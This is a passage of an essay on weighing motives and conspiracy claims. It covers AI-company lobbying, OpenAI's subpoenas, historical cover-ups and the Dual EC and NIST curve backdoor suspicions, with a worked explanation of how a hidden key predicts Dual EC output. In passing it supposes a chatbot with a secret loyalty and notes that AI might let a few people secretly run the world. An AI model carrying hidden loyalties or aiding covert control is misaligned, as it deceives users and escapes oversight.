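Amodei's first reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), presented honesty about both risks and benefits as part of the company's basic principle. His posts in August 2026 gave critics more to check. He said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and help their challengers, and that SB 53 completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The claim about SB 53 is nearly right. The heaviest duties apply only to developers above that threshold, but a smaller company that trains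 a very large model still has some duties. The exemption is fairly good evidence that Anthropic didn't support SB 53 to crush start-ups, but weaker evidence that it wasn't trying to hurt competitors just above the threshold.

It also helps to ask whether someone gave the same warning before they had the motive. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known paper on AI accidents, in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Protecting the company can't have been his motive then, although he could have learned since that voicing such worries benefits it.

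In October 2026, critics got a better look at what Anthropic wants. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that Politico obtained a confidential draft that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Politico's three sources were anonymous, like Baker's, but Politico also had the document and Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own, so readers no longer need to trust the sources.

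The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would override some state AI laws. Companies could pay the independent evaluators who test their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Some of this would clearly suit Anthropic. But the bill would limit the government's power to stop a release, which fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic wants to frighten the government into strict control.

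Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had argued publicly for these ideas for months and had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see it as a bill. So most of the bill's aims were public, though its wording was secret. Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, likewise describes a company on the defensive. If everyone who warns about AI were working for Anthropic, we would expect them to have welcomed its bill more warmly.

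Whether a rule would entrench Anthropic is mostly a question of economics, and people can answer it without knowing Amodei's motives. Kahn compares AI companies to restaurants. Big chains cope with food safety rules more easily than small ones, but San Francisco still has over 3,000 restaurants. The comparison somewhat understates the risk of entrenchment, because opening a restaurant doesn't require billions of dollars' worth of chips.

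### From grants to a "machine"

Some of the language that circulated in September 2026 went further. A phrase like "globalist scheme" names no person, act or date, so nobody can check it. A more substantive post on X that month, by Bass (2026), calls for a congressional investigation of what he terms the "Anthropic Network". He first writes that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, put Anthropic stock into the Good Ventures Foundation, where its value grew from $500 million to over $7.7 billion in about 16 months. According to Bass, the foundation is the main funder of a network that includes METR, which tests Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI.

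Foundations generally record their holdings and grants, so reporters can check these figures. If the figures are right, METR has a conflict of interest that anyone relying on its tests should know about, including the forecasters who shortened their timelines because of its report on Anthropic.

Bass then infers that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", that it can't afford to disrupt Anthropic's growth, and that the network is a "machine" for producing fear. But a grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic stock is not a salary from Anthropic. METR has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits.

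The financial incentive that Bass describes may also be small. Using his figure of $7.7 billion, if a flattering METR report raised the value of Anthropic's stock by 1%, the foundation would be $77 million richer. If it gave away 5% of its wealth each year, it would have another $3.85 million to give, and if METR received 1% of that, METR would gain $38,500 a year. These percentages are invented, but they would have to be much higher for the money to be worth risking METR's reputation.

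Two of Bass's other points are better. An organisation may hesitate to annoy a major funder whatever happens to the stock price. Bass also says that people move between these organisations and belong to one community. If so, they may share mistaken assumptions without anyone coordinating them, and ten of their reports could deserve little more weight than one. The remedy is to look for tests by people outside that community. However, not all of METR's results are what Bass would predict. Its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, which does not help promote the technology.

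Bass argues that the warnings would get louder as the money grew, whatever the facts. That may be true, but they would also get louder if AI were becoming more dangerous, so we can't tell which is happening from the volume alone.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had a similar suspicion about its own critics. Elon Musk, a co-founder, had sued the company over its move away from being a nonprofit. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Particle News reports that six of them had no part in the lawsuit and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. The subpoenas asked about donors and about any communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

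OpenAI had some reason to be curious. Musk was suing it, owned a competitor and had offered to buy it for $97.4 billion. Several groups had recently begun campaigning against its restructuring, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company wanted to know who had funded them and whether they had coordinated with Musk. Ann O'Leary, one of its lawyers, said the goal was transparency about funders who might own stakes in competitors.

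Musk's hostility and the groups' criticism were real, but the connection between them was a guess. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI suspected a link to Musk because the chair of one group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. Anyone who searches seven organisations for traces of a famous businessman will probably find a coincidence like this, so finding one should barely have made a link to Musk seem more likely.

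The groups that OpenAI subpoenaed denied having any money from Musk and thought OpenAI wanted to intimidate them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces an account from one of them, the AI policy group Encode, of a sheriff's deputy arriving at a staff member's home with a demand for private messages to California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 at the time. OpenAI said that the subpoenas were part of the Musk case and were meant to preserve evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

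The demands, their timing and their cost are documented. The claim that OpenAI meant to intimidate the groups is an inference, as is OpenAI's own claim about Musk, but it has better support. OpenAI had little need for a student's messages about a state bill if it only wanted to know about Musk's money. But lawyers routinely ask for more than they need. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann said in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the groups faced heavy legal fees whether they complied or fought, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those fees. Some OpenAI employees also questioned the tactic in public. Because they criticised their employer under their own names, they are good witnesses to how it looked from inside, though not necessarily to what the lawyers intended.

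The courts did little to support OpenAI's suspicion. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported that in August 2025 a federal magistrate judge blocked, at least temporarily, further demands for evidence about Musk's offer and any involvement by Meta. According to Encode, a magistrate judge also criticised OpenAI's conduct in gathering evidence more generally. The case went to trial in 2026, and in May a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI won, but a verdict about a missed deadline doesn't show whether Musk was behind the nonprofits or whether OpenAI was trying to scare them.

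It is reasonable to ask who funds a campaign, and equally reasonable to ask this of OpenAI, which funded an advocacy coalition without disclosing it. The Decoder also describes a political fund called Leading the Future, through which technology investors and AI firms had raised more than $100 million to fight regulation. The fund warned of a "vast force" trying to slow AI down. Its opponents could say the same about the fund and cite the amount it raised as evidence.

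### What a motive can and can't show

People with a motive to make a claim are more likely to make it even if it is false, so their statements have a lower likelihood ratio. Suppose a rival of Northlake announces that the chatbot has a secret loyalty. The rival would benefit from the announcement whether or not it was true, so say it would make it 90% of the time if the claim were true and 85% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so an initial probability of 2% stays at about 2%. If an auditor with nothing to gain would make the same claim 80% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, the ratio is 16, and the probability rises from 2% to about 25%.

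The rival's announcement is nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't count against the claim. It would do so only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that the rival was more likely to accuse Northlake when Northlake was innocent than when it was guilty. Hardly anyone behaves like that. So at most, a motive normally makes the speaker's word worthless as evidence, which leaves the claim as probable as it was before they spoke. If the rival also publishes a test that anyone can repeat, its motive matters much less, because other people can check the result.

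Everyone in these disputes has a possible motive:

| Speaker | Claim | Possible gain | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Powerful models need outside testing | Rules that suit it, and a reputation for powerful models | Which companies its proposals would cover |
| OpenAI | A competitor may be funding its critics | Opponents who look bought | The groups' funding records |
| Nonprofit critics | OpenAI is trying to intimidate them | Donations and attention | The wording of the subpoenas |
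| Investors such as Baker | Regulation would concentrate power | Fewer limits on companies they might invest in | How similar rules affected competition elsewhere |
| Officials such as Sacks | The warnings are a tactic | Support for the policy they prefer | Whether the warnings came before the commercial interest |
| Worried employees | The strongest models are unsafe | More say over what their company does | Test results |

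Having a motive to make a claim doesn't refute it, because people can have motives to make contradictory claims. Some people would profit if the public believed that the strongest models were dangerous, others would profit if the public believed that they weren't, and one of those beliefs must be true.

People are also much quicker to notice motives on the other side than on their own. Amodei, who has faced many accusations about his own motives, accused rival executives in November of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" when they talked about human control. He may be right about their motives, but that wouldn't make human control a bad idea. He also complained that these executives don't do anything different in their products. Customers can check that by comparing the products, whatever the executives' motives are.

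## How earlier suspicions were confirmed or refuted

Most of today's disputes about AI companies are unresolved. Older suspicions about companies and governments are easier to study, because courts, official inquiries and leaked files have since shown who was right. To learn from them, we have to ask what outsiders could have known at each stage before the answer came out.

### Tobacco

By 1950, British and American researchers had found that people with lung cancer were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. In December 1953, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response. The next month they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research.

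A careful reader in 1954 couldn't have confidently called this a lie. The companies had an obvious motive, but some respected scientists also doubted that smoking caused cancer. R. A. Fisher, a leading statistician, still doubted it several years later. The reader also couldn't see the companies' files. In February 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed the research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

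After a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, it became much harder to believe that tobacco companies honestly doubted it. They kept denying it for decades. By the late 1960s, an outsider should have thought the companies probably knew that smoking causes cancer, since their scientists could read the same studies as everyone else. That still didn't prove they were lying, because executives could have avoided believing something that would ruin them.

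In 1988 the family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer, took three tobacco companies to trial, using some of the companies' internal documents as evidence. Judge H. Lee Sarokin ruled that a jury could find a conspiracy "vast in its scope, devious in its purpose and devastating in its results". The jury ordered one company to pay damages but rejected the conspiracy claim.

Much better evidence began to come out in 1994. In April, seven tobacco executives told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were quoting files that a paralegal, Merrell Williams, had copied while working for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson. In one, from 1963, the company's top lawyer had written that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. Lawsuits by American states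 then forced the industry to hand over tens of millions of pages. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

The case for quitting smoking never depended on whether the tobacco companies were conspiring, so someone who doubted the conspiracy in 1970 had as much reason to quit as someone who was sure of it.

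### Tuskegee

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began studying about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, of whom 399 had syphilis. Its doctors wanted to see how untreated syphilis progresses, but they told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". They withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s.

The doctors deceived the men but published about a dozen articles on the study for their own profession, beginning in 1936. A doctor who read one in 1955 would have learned that hundreds of men had gone without treatment for a curable and sometimes fatal disease, and should have concluded that something was badly wrong. The reader would have had to infer the deception, but that was easy because few people would knowingly give up a cure in return for hot meals and burial money.

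The men themselves had much less evidence. In a letter from the study's early years, local health officials invited them to have a spinal tap, calling it their "last chance for special free treatment". The spinal tap was painful and did nothing for their illness, but the men had no good way to check the officials' claim.

Irwin Schatz, a young doctor in Detroit, did draw the right conclusion from the articles. He wrote to the researchers in 1965 to object, and nobody replied. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, began complaining internally in 1966. In 1969 the government asked a panel of doctors whether the study should continue, and they decided that it should. Buxtun eventually gave his documents to the Associated Press, whose reporter Jean Heller broke the story in July 1972. An official advisory panel found that the study had been ethically unjustified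 from the start, and the government ended it.

A doctor objected in 1965, so in 1970 it would have been wrong to argue that a scandal like this was impossible because a doctor would have objected.

Many people later believed the even worse claim that the doctors had infected the men with syphilis. The study's records show instead that the researchers recruited men who already had the disease.

### COINTELPRO

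In the 1960s many American activists suspected the FBI was sabotaging their groups as well as watching them. An outsider in 1968 had good reason to believe it was watching, because FBI informers had testified in public trials. There was much less evidence of sabotage. A man who said the FBI had written the anonymous letter that broke up his marriage couldn't prove it, and a jealous acquaintance could have written it instead.

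In March 1971, activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole its files. In one of them, an official recommended interviewing more dissidents because it would "enhance the paranoia endemic in these circles" and make them think there was an agent behind every mailbox. The attorney general asked newspapers not to publish the files, which made it hard to doubt they were genuine.

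Another document contained the unfamiliar word COINTELPRO. The television reporter Carl Stern sued to find out what it meant, and in December 1973 the FBI released the first memos that explained it. In 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church reported that the FBI had approved more than 2,000 COINTELPRO operations between 1956 and 1971. Some indeed involved letters meant to break up marriages. In 1964 the FBI also sent Martin Luther King a recording from his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

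After that, nobody could reasonably deny the sabotage, but this didn't confirm everything people blamed on the FBI. Some suspected it of having King killed. Its campaign against him was a good reason to investigate that suspicion, but not to assume it was true. A House committee that investigated the murder in the late 1970s condemned the campaign but found no evidence that any government agency had taken part in the assassination.

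### Watergate

The Watergate case moved much faster. Police caught five burglars in the Democratic Party's offices on 17 June 1972. Within days, reporters knew that one of them, James McCord, ran security for Nixon's re-election committee. A careful reader that week should have suspected the campaign, but overzealous subordinates could plausibly have been responsible, and there was no evidence against Nixon himself.

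By the spring of 1973 a cover-up was likely, because McCord had written to the trial judge that witnesses had lied and defendants were under pressure to keep quiet. In June the former White House lawyer John Dean accused Nixon directly. It was Dean's word against the president's until an aide revealed that Nixon recorded his conversations. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes. In one, recorded six days after the burglary, he approved a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. He resigned within days of the tape's release. It proved the cover-up, but nobody has shown that Nixon ordered the burglary.

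### A random number generator that could have a key

In two later cases, people suspected the NSA of secretly weakening the cryptographic standards that protect private messages. The NSA helps secure American communications and also breaks other people's codes, so it had reasons both to improve the standards and to sabotage them.

Computers protect messages with numbers that outsiders must not be able to guess. They get these from a random number generator, a program that turns a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who can predict the stream can usually read the messages. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American technical standards, approved four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the NSA.

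Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy, but working out the number s from the points P and sP is practically impossible. The standard specifies two points, P and Q. At each step the generator has a secret number s, produces its output from sQ, and uses sP to make its next secret number.

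Now suppose that somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can recover sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

Nobody can calculate d from P and Q, but whoever created the two points could have chosen d first. They could then use d to work out the generator's next secret number from one of its outputs, and so predict all the later output. The generator removes 16 bits from each output as a precaution, but that leaves at most 65,536 possibilities to try.

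Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson explained this in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, presented at a conference in August 2007. They tested the attack with their own Q, whose key they knew, and 32 bytes of output were always enough for it to work. They stressed that they weren't accusing NIST of deliberately planting a backdoor. They didn't know where the official Q came from, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had its key.

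### What people should have thought in 2007

There were several reasons for suspicion. Nobody had explained Q. The generator was about a thousand times slower than the other three, and its output was slightly biased. The standard allowed users to create their own points, but products that did so couldn't get government certification (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, *Dual EC*, 2015).

But there was also a good argument against a deliberate backdoor. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier (2007) wrote that Dual EC made no sense as a trapdoor, because the weakness was public and the generator was too slow for anyone to use willingly. One contributor to a blog discussion from the same day, *Is there a backdoor in NIST’s SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), thought a backdoor unlikely and the accusation unfair to the NSA. Given what was public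 at the time, any probability of a deliberate backdoor from about 10% to 50% seems defensible.

People who disagreed about how likely a backdoor was could still agree on what to do. Schneier advised against using Dual EC under any circumstances. The same standard offered three faster generators, so avoiding Dual EC had almost no downside, and even a small chance of a backdoor was reason enough to do so.

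NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG in its standard and told Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. But someone could have kept those numbers on a piece of paper, so the lack of evidence was hardly reassuring.

Emails that became public in 2014 would have raised the probability a lot. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who worked on the standard, where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was essentially the public half of a pair whose other half was a random private key. That key is what an attacker needs. He added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. According to Bernstein and his co-authors, the other way would have made it much harder for the designers to know the key. Kelsey later wrote that he hadn't understood why this mattered.

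### The leaked documents

In September 2013 Ball, Borger and colleagues reported that memos Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness. The NSA had written the standard, pushed it on the international standards body and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". It was also spending more than $250 million a year on a project to make commercial technology easier to spy on, partly by secretly influencing its design.

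That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. This answered Schneier's objection, because customers could end up using the slow generator without choosing it. According to *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015), RSA never denied the payment but said it would never take a bribe to weaken its customers' protection.

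NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC as soon as the news broke. The following April, NIST (2014) removed it from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It made the removal final a year later.

Nobody has published the key, so nobody outside the NSA knows for certain that the agency has one. Bernstein and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers put their own points into real security software. With one version of RSA's product, they recovered the generator's secret state in under three seconds. This proves that a key would work, but not that the NSA kept one. Richard George, a former NSA official, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to want something so slow. His account fits poorly with the NSA paying RSA to install it. Michael Wertheimer, another senior NSA figure, defended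 the agency in a mathematics journal, but critics replying in Notices of the AMS (2015) noted that he never directly denied the backdoor.

The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that "you never really get absolute proof" of a backdoor, because an innocent explanation is always possible, but he considers this one effectively confirmed. That seems right, since an innocent explanation would have to account for the emails, the memos and the payment together.

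### The unexplained seeds

The other suspicion concerned elliptic curves that NIST has recommended since 2000 and that now protect much of the internet. A few rare curves produce codes that are easy to break. In 1997 mathematicians had just published a new class of these weak curves, and the people writing the standards worried there might be others. They wanted curves chosen at random, and the NSA offered to supply them.

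To show that it hadn't picked special curves, the NSA produced each one by putting a starting number, called a seed, through a scrambling function. Anyone can repeat this and get the same curve, but nobody can choose a curve first and work back to a seed. However, the NSA never explained where the seeds came from, and it could have tried huge numbers of them until one gave a curve that it secretly knew how to break.

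The unexplained NIST curves looked more suspicious after the Snowden leaks. The cryptographer Ron Rivest, reviewing NIST's work, recommended changing the standard because of them, according to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) examined how a dishonest authority could rig the choice of curves, but made clear that it was not a history of which standards had been sabotaged. Even after the mystery was resolved, Cook (2026) wrote in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that people had suspected the NSA "not without reason", given what it did with Dual EC.

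But the evidence was much weaker than for Dual EC, because nobody had found any weakness in the curves. A key to Dual EC was mathematically certain to exist, and the question was whether anyone had it.

Koblitz and Menezes argued that a hidden weakness was unlikely. If the NSA knew how to break one in every 2^40 (about a trillion) of the curves that everyone else considered safe, it would have had to try around 2^48 seeds to find one, because only about one random curve in 2^8 meets the usual safety requirements. There are so many curves that about 2^209 of them would be weak, and outside mathematicians would have had to overlook this whole family since 1997.

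In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange told Koblitz and Menezes about a cleverer search that would work with a family of only 2^61 weak curves and would involve examining about 2^70 curves. Koblitz and Menezes accepted that they had overstated the difficulty, but replied that the search was almost certainly still beyond the NSA's computers in 1997. They also pointed out that the agency's curves came from its defensive branch, before most of the misconduct that Snowden revealed. Someone weighing this evidence in 2020 should therefore have thought a backdoor very unlikely, but could still reasonably have asked for an explanation.

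### What the clock revealed

According to the best available account, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the exact words. Solinas died in 2023. That year Valsorda offered a prize to anyone who could find the phrases, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*.

In October 2026 Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that an internal version of the company's model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from a computer's clock. The seed of the best-known curve, P-256, appears if the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Anthropic benefits from stories about how clever its models are, but Valsorda reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he wrote his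 own version of the program and got the same seeds.

The match can't be a coincidence. There are 2^160 possible seeds. Starting the generator from every second of 1997 and 1998, and taking the first 10,000 seeds each time, would produce fewer than 2^40. The chance of hitting a particular seed by luck is therefore below 1 in 2^120, or about 1 in 10^36.

The NSA could still have cheated by choosing when to start the clock. Valsorda allows for this by supposing that it could pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves each time. That gives about 63 million × 16, or roughly a billion (2^30), choices. Bernstein and Lange's search needed about a trillion times as many. Even if the NSA had also tried a thousand different generators, it would have had only about 2^40 choices. It would have had a good chance of finding a weak curve among a billion only if about one curve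 in a billion were weak, and it is very hard to believe that mathematicians would have missed such a large family for nearly thirty years.

Some details remain unexplained. The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda suspects a bug but found no good explanation. Owen (2026) adds in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that the origin of one seed for a less used family of curves is still unknown. Keeley pointed out that even a correct explanation usually leaves some facts unexplained. These gaps don't restore the case for a backdoor, because Valsorda's 16 choices already allow generously for the skipped seeds.

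Koblitz and Menezes mention two other episodes involving the NSA. In the early 1990s, supporters of a competing method claimed that the agency had hidden a backdoor in a digital signature standard, but they offered no evidence, and nobody has found one. In 1995 the NSA changed another standard without saying why. About ten years later, researchers discovered an attack that worked on the original version but not on the changed one, so the agency had probably been fixing a flaw. Of the four interventions, one almost certainly contained a backdoor and one made people safer. Four remembered cases are too few to estimate reliably how often the NSA's interventions are malicious, but they show that an unexplained decision by the agency isn't always sinister.

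### What the confirmed cases have in common

| Case | What the plotters wanted | Began | Decisive documents | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | To keep selling cigarettes | 1953 | From 1994 | 41 |
| Tuskegee | To observe untreated syphilis | 1932 | 1972 | 40 |
| COINTELPRO | To disrupt particular political groups | 1956 | From 1971 | 15 |
| Watergate | To spy on opponents and hide it | 1972 | 1974 | 2 |
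| Dual EC | To read protected messages | By 2003 | 2013 | 10 or more |

All five had limited aims. The tobacco companies wanted to protect their sales and did not need to control the newspapers that carried their advertisements. Investigators could also name the company, the office and usually the person who signed the memo.

Settling each case took documents or recordings. The plotters kept these records because they couldn't do the work without them. An agency running 2,000 operations needs files to keep track of them, and doctors need records to follow 600 patients for forty years. Insiders Buxtun and Williams leaked some of the records, activists stole the FBI's files, courts obtained Nixon's tapes and most of the tobacco papers, and journalists made the material public.

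This pattern can help investigators decide where to look, but it is a poor test of whether a suspicion is true. The suspicion about the curve seeds also involved a limited aim, an identifiable agency and records that might have existed, yet it was almost certainly wrong. Even Pizzagate involved named suspects and leaked emails. The accusation against Northlake, with its four suspects and training records, also fits the pattern well, but this should barely raise anyone's confidence that it is true.

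### The plots that aren't on the list

The bigger problem is that the table, like Grimes's leak rates, leaves out every plot that stayed secret.

Suppose there were 100 plots and half of them left written records. If investigators exposed 40% of the plots with records and 2% of those without, they would find 20 plots with records and 1 without. About 95% of known conspiracies would then have written records, although only half of all conspiracies did. So the written records in the table may reflect how people prove conspiracies more than how plotters behave. The exposure is even less informative, since every confirmed case must have come out somehow.

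The limited aims of these plots are harder to explain away. A plot to run the world would normally need more helpers than a plot to sell cigarettes, and would give more people a reason to expose it. If such plots were common, at least a few failed ones should have come to light. Coups do have large aims, and many have succeeded, but their leaders stop hiding once they take power. There is no confirmed example of a group that secretly ran the world for decades. This argument assumes that large aims require many helpers, and Davidson and his colleagues think AI could change that.

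Historians also occasionally find a plot that hardly anyone had suspected. While researching the Tuskegee study, Susan Reverby went through the papers of John Cutler, one of its doctors. She discovered that between 1946 and 1948 he had led a project in Guatemala in which American researchers deliberately exposed prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients to sexually transmitted diseases. A presidential commission concluded in 2011 that they had exposed about 1,300 people. The project had stayed secret for more than sixty years. It too had a limited aim and identifiable plotters, which is some evidence that these features aren't just a result of where people usually look. But Reverby could find it only because Cutler had kept his papers, so we can't learn from it about plots that left no records.

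The eight burglars who exposed COINTELPRO were themselves conspirators, and they kept their identities secret from a large FBI investigation. The public learned who most of them were only when they agreed to talk, more than forty years after the burglary.

The burglars took nearly everything in the office, so their haul, like the scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients, wasn't limited to what already looked suspicious. That makes it less biased than most evidence of plots. By the burglars' own count, about 40% of the documents concerned political surveillance. The haul is far better evidence of how the office spent its time than a single memo from a whistleblower would have been, but it covers only one office.

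The Snowden files are so broad that what they lack also counts as evidence. Koblitz and Menezes noted that nobody who had seen the files reported any sign that the NSA was ahead of outside mathematicians at breaking elliptic curves. This was a reason to doubt the theory about the seeds eleven years before anyone traced them. But it was a limited reason, because the NSA restricted its codebreaking programme to a small group, and according to Ball and colleagues, Snowden doesn't seem to have been in that group.

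## Hidden influence by AI companies and systems since 2025

Since 2025, several cases of hidden influence involving AI have come out much faster than what the tobacco companies hid for forty years, some within hours. In these cases, a company, a political group, a university team and somebody inside xAI concealed different things from different people.

### A coalition that didn't name its funder

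In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill to protect children who use chatbots. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, then proposed a state ballot measure with similar rules, and OpenAI responded with a rival measure. In January 2026 they merged the two proposals, and Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI both supported the resulting Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would require AI companies to use technology to work out which users are children, and would give parents more control. OpenAI did not hide its support for the measure itself, and its representative Chris Lehane discussed the company's reasons in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*.

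OpenAI was much less open about the group that campaigned for the measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. The San Francisco Standard broke this story in spring 2026, and most later accounts rely on its report. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* repeats the main finding that OpenAI "entirely funded" the coalition, while the coalition's website and its messages to child-safety groups did not mention the company. Some groups supported the coalition without realising they were helping OpenAI. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that it was "a very grimy feeling", but did not accuse anyone of outright lying.

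Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, gives more of the Standard's details on its blog. Three OpenAI lawyers formed the campaign committee on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement. The coalition's February emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and mentioned OpenAI only in the fine print. Its March emails didn't mention OpenAI at all. Careful readers could have found OpenAI's name in the February emails, so the concealment was less complete than Gizmodo's summary suggests. Two of the coalition's 14 members resigned after learning about the funding. Futurism adds that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had declined to join.

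The $10 million figure that often appears in these accounts comes from a different newspaper, the Wall Street Journal. According to Gizmodo, the Journal reported in January that OpenAI had pledged this sum to promote the Act. Gizmodo adds that nobody outside knows how much of it went to the coalition. It would therefore be wrong to say that "OpenAI secretly gave the coalition $10 million," because the pledge was already public and the coalition's share is unknown.

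OpenAI didn't answer Gizmodo's questions, but it could fairly point out that its involvement was never a complete secret. NBC Bay Area told viewers that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. That is an odd description, though, because OpenAI's own lawyers founded the coalition. On 17 March, the day the coalition launched publicly, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, publicised a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot initiative. Campaigners who followed the issue closely clearly knew whose initiative it was. The groups that felt misled had taken the coalition's emails at face value.

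Gizmodo also suggests a hidden motive. The Act would require age checks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heads another company that provides them, which the article calls "probably a coincidence." This suggestion is much weaker than the rest of the story, because Common Sense Media wrote the measure and OpenAI had a more direct reason to want a say in it. According to EPIC, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT, and the measure would limit families' ability to sue.

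The evidence indicates that OpenAI paid for a campaign that recruited child-safety groups while playing down or omitting OpenAI's role. It doesn't establish who decided to leave out OpenAI's name, but an oversight is hard to believe because the February emails show that somebody had already thought about where to put it. The omission also looks bad because OpenAI had recently subpoenaed its critics to find out who funded them.

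### Paid videos about China

In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that a nonprofit called Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote its message without their followers being told who was behind it. Build American AI belongs to Leading the Future, the political fund that warned of a "vast force" trying to slow AI down. The campaign began with lifestyle influencers praising American innovation in AI, then turned to the threat from China.

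The newsletter *The Influence Machine* reports that in the second phase, in April, a marketing agency called SM4 offered influencers $5,000 per video and passed on sample scripts. One script was about China stealing American jobs, and another ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency wanted creators with left-of-centre audiences, especially women who post about family life. When Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative replied. Viewers who thought they were hearing a mother's own opinion would probably have trusted it less if they had known she was paid.

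OpenAI and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, both denied giving the effort corporate support. Their denials are compatible with Lorenz's report, which traced the fund's money to people affiliated with such companies. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale. But a press release from the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad Campaign* (2026), presents the companies themselves as the funders. That is fair for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which publicly backed the fund. The claim about OpenAI and Palantir goes beyond what Lorenz found, and both companies deny it.

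Because the donation came from OpenAI's president, it is evidence of what he wants, not of a company decision to pay for the campaign. That is only mildly reassuring, since he has a lot of influence over the company. The donation also doesn't show that he knew about the scripts. Donors to a fund of more than $100 million rarely read the briefs that its nonprofit's marketing agency sends to influencers.

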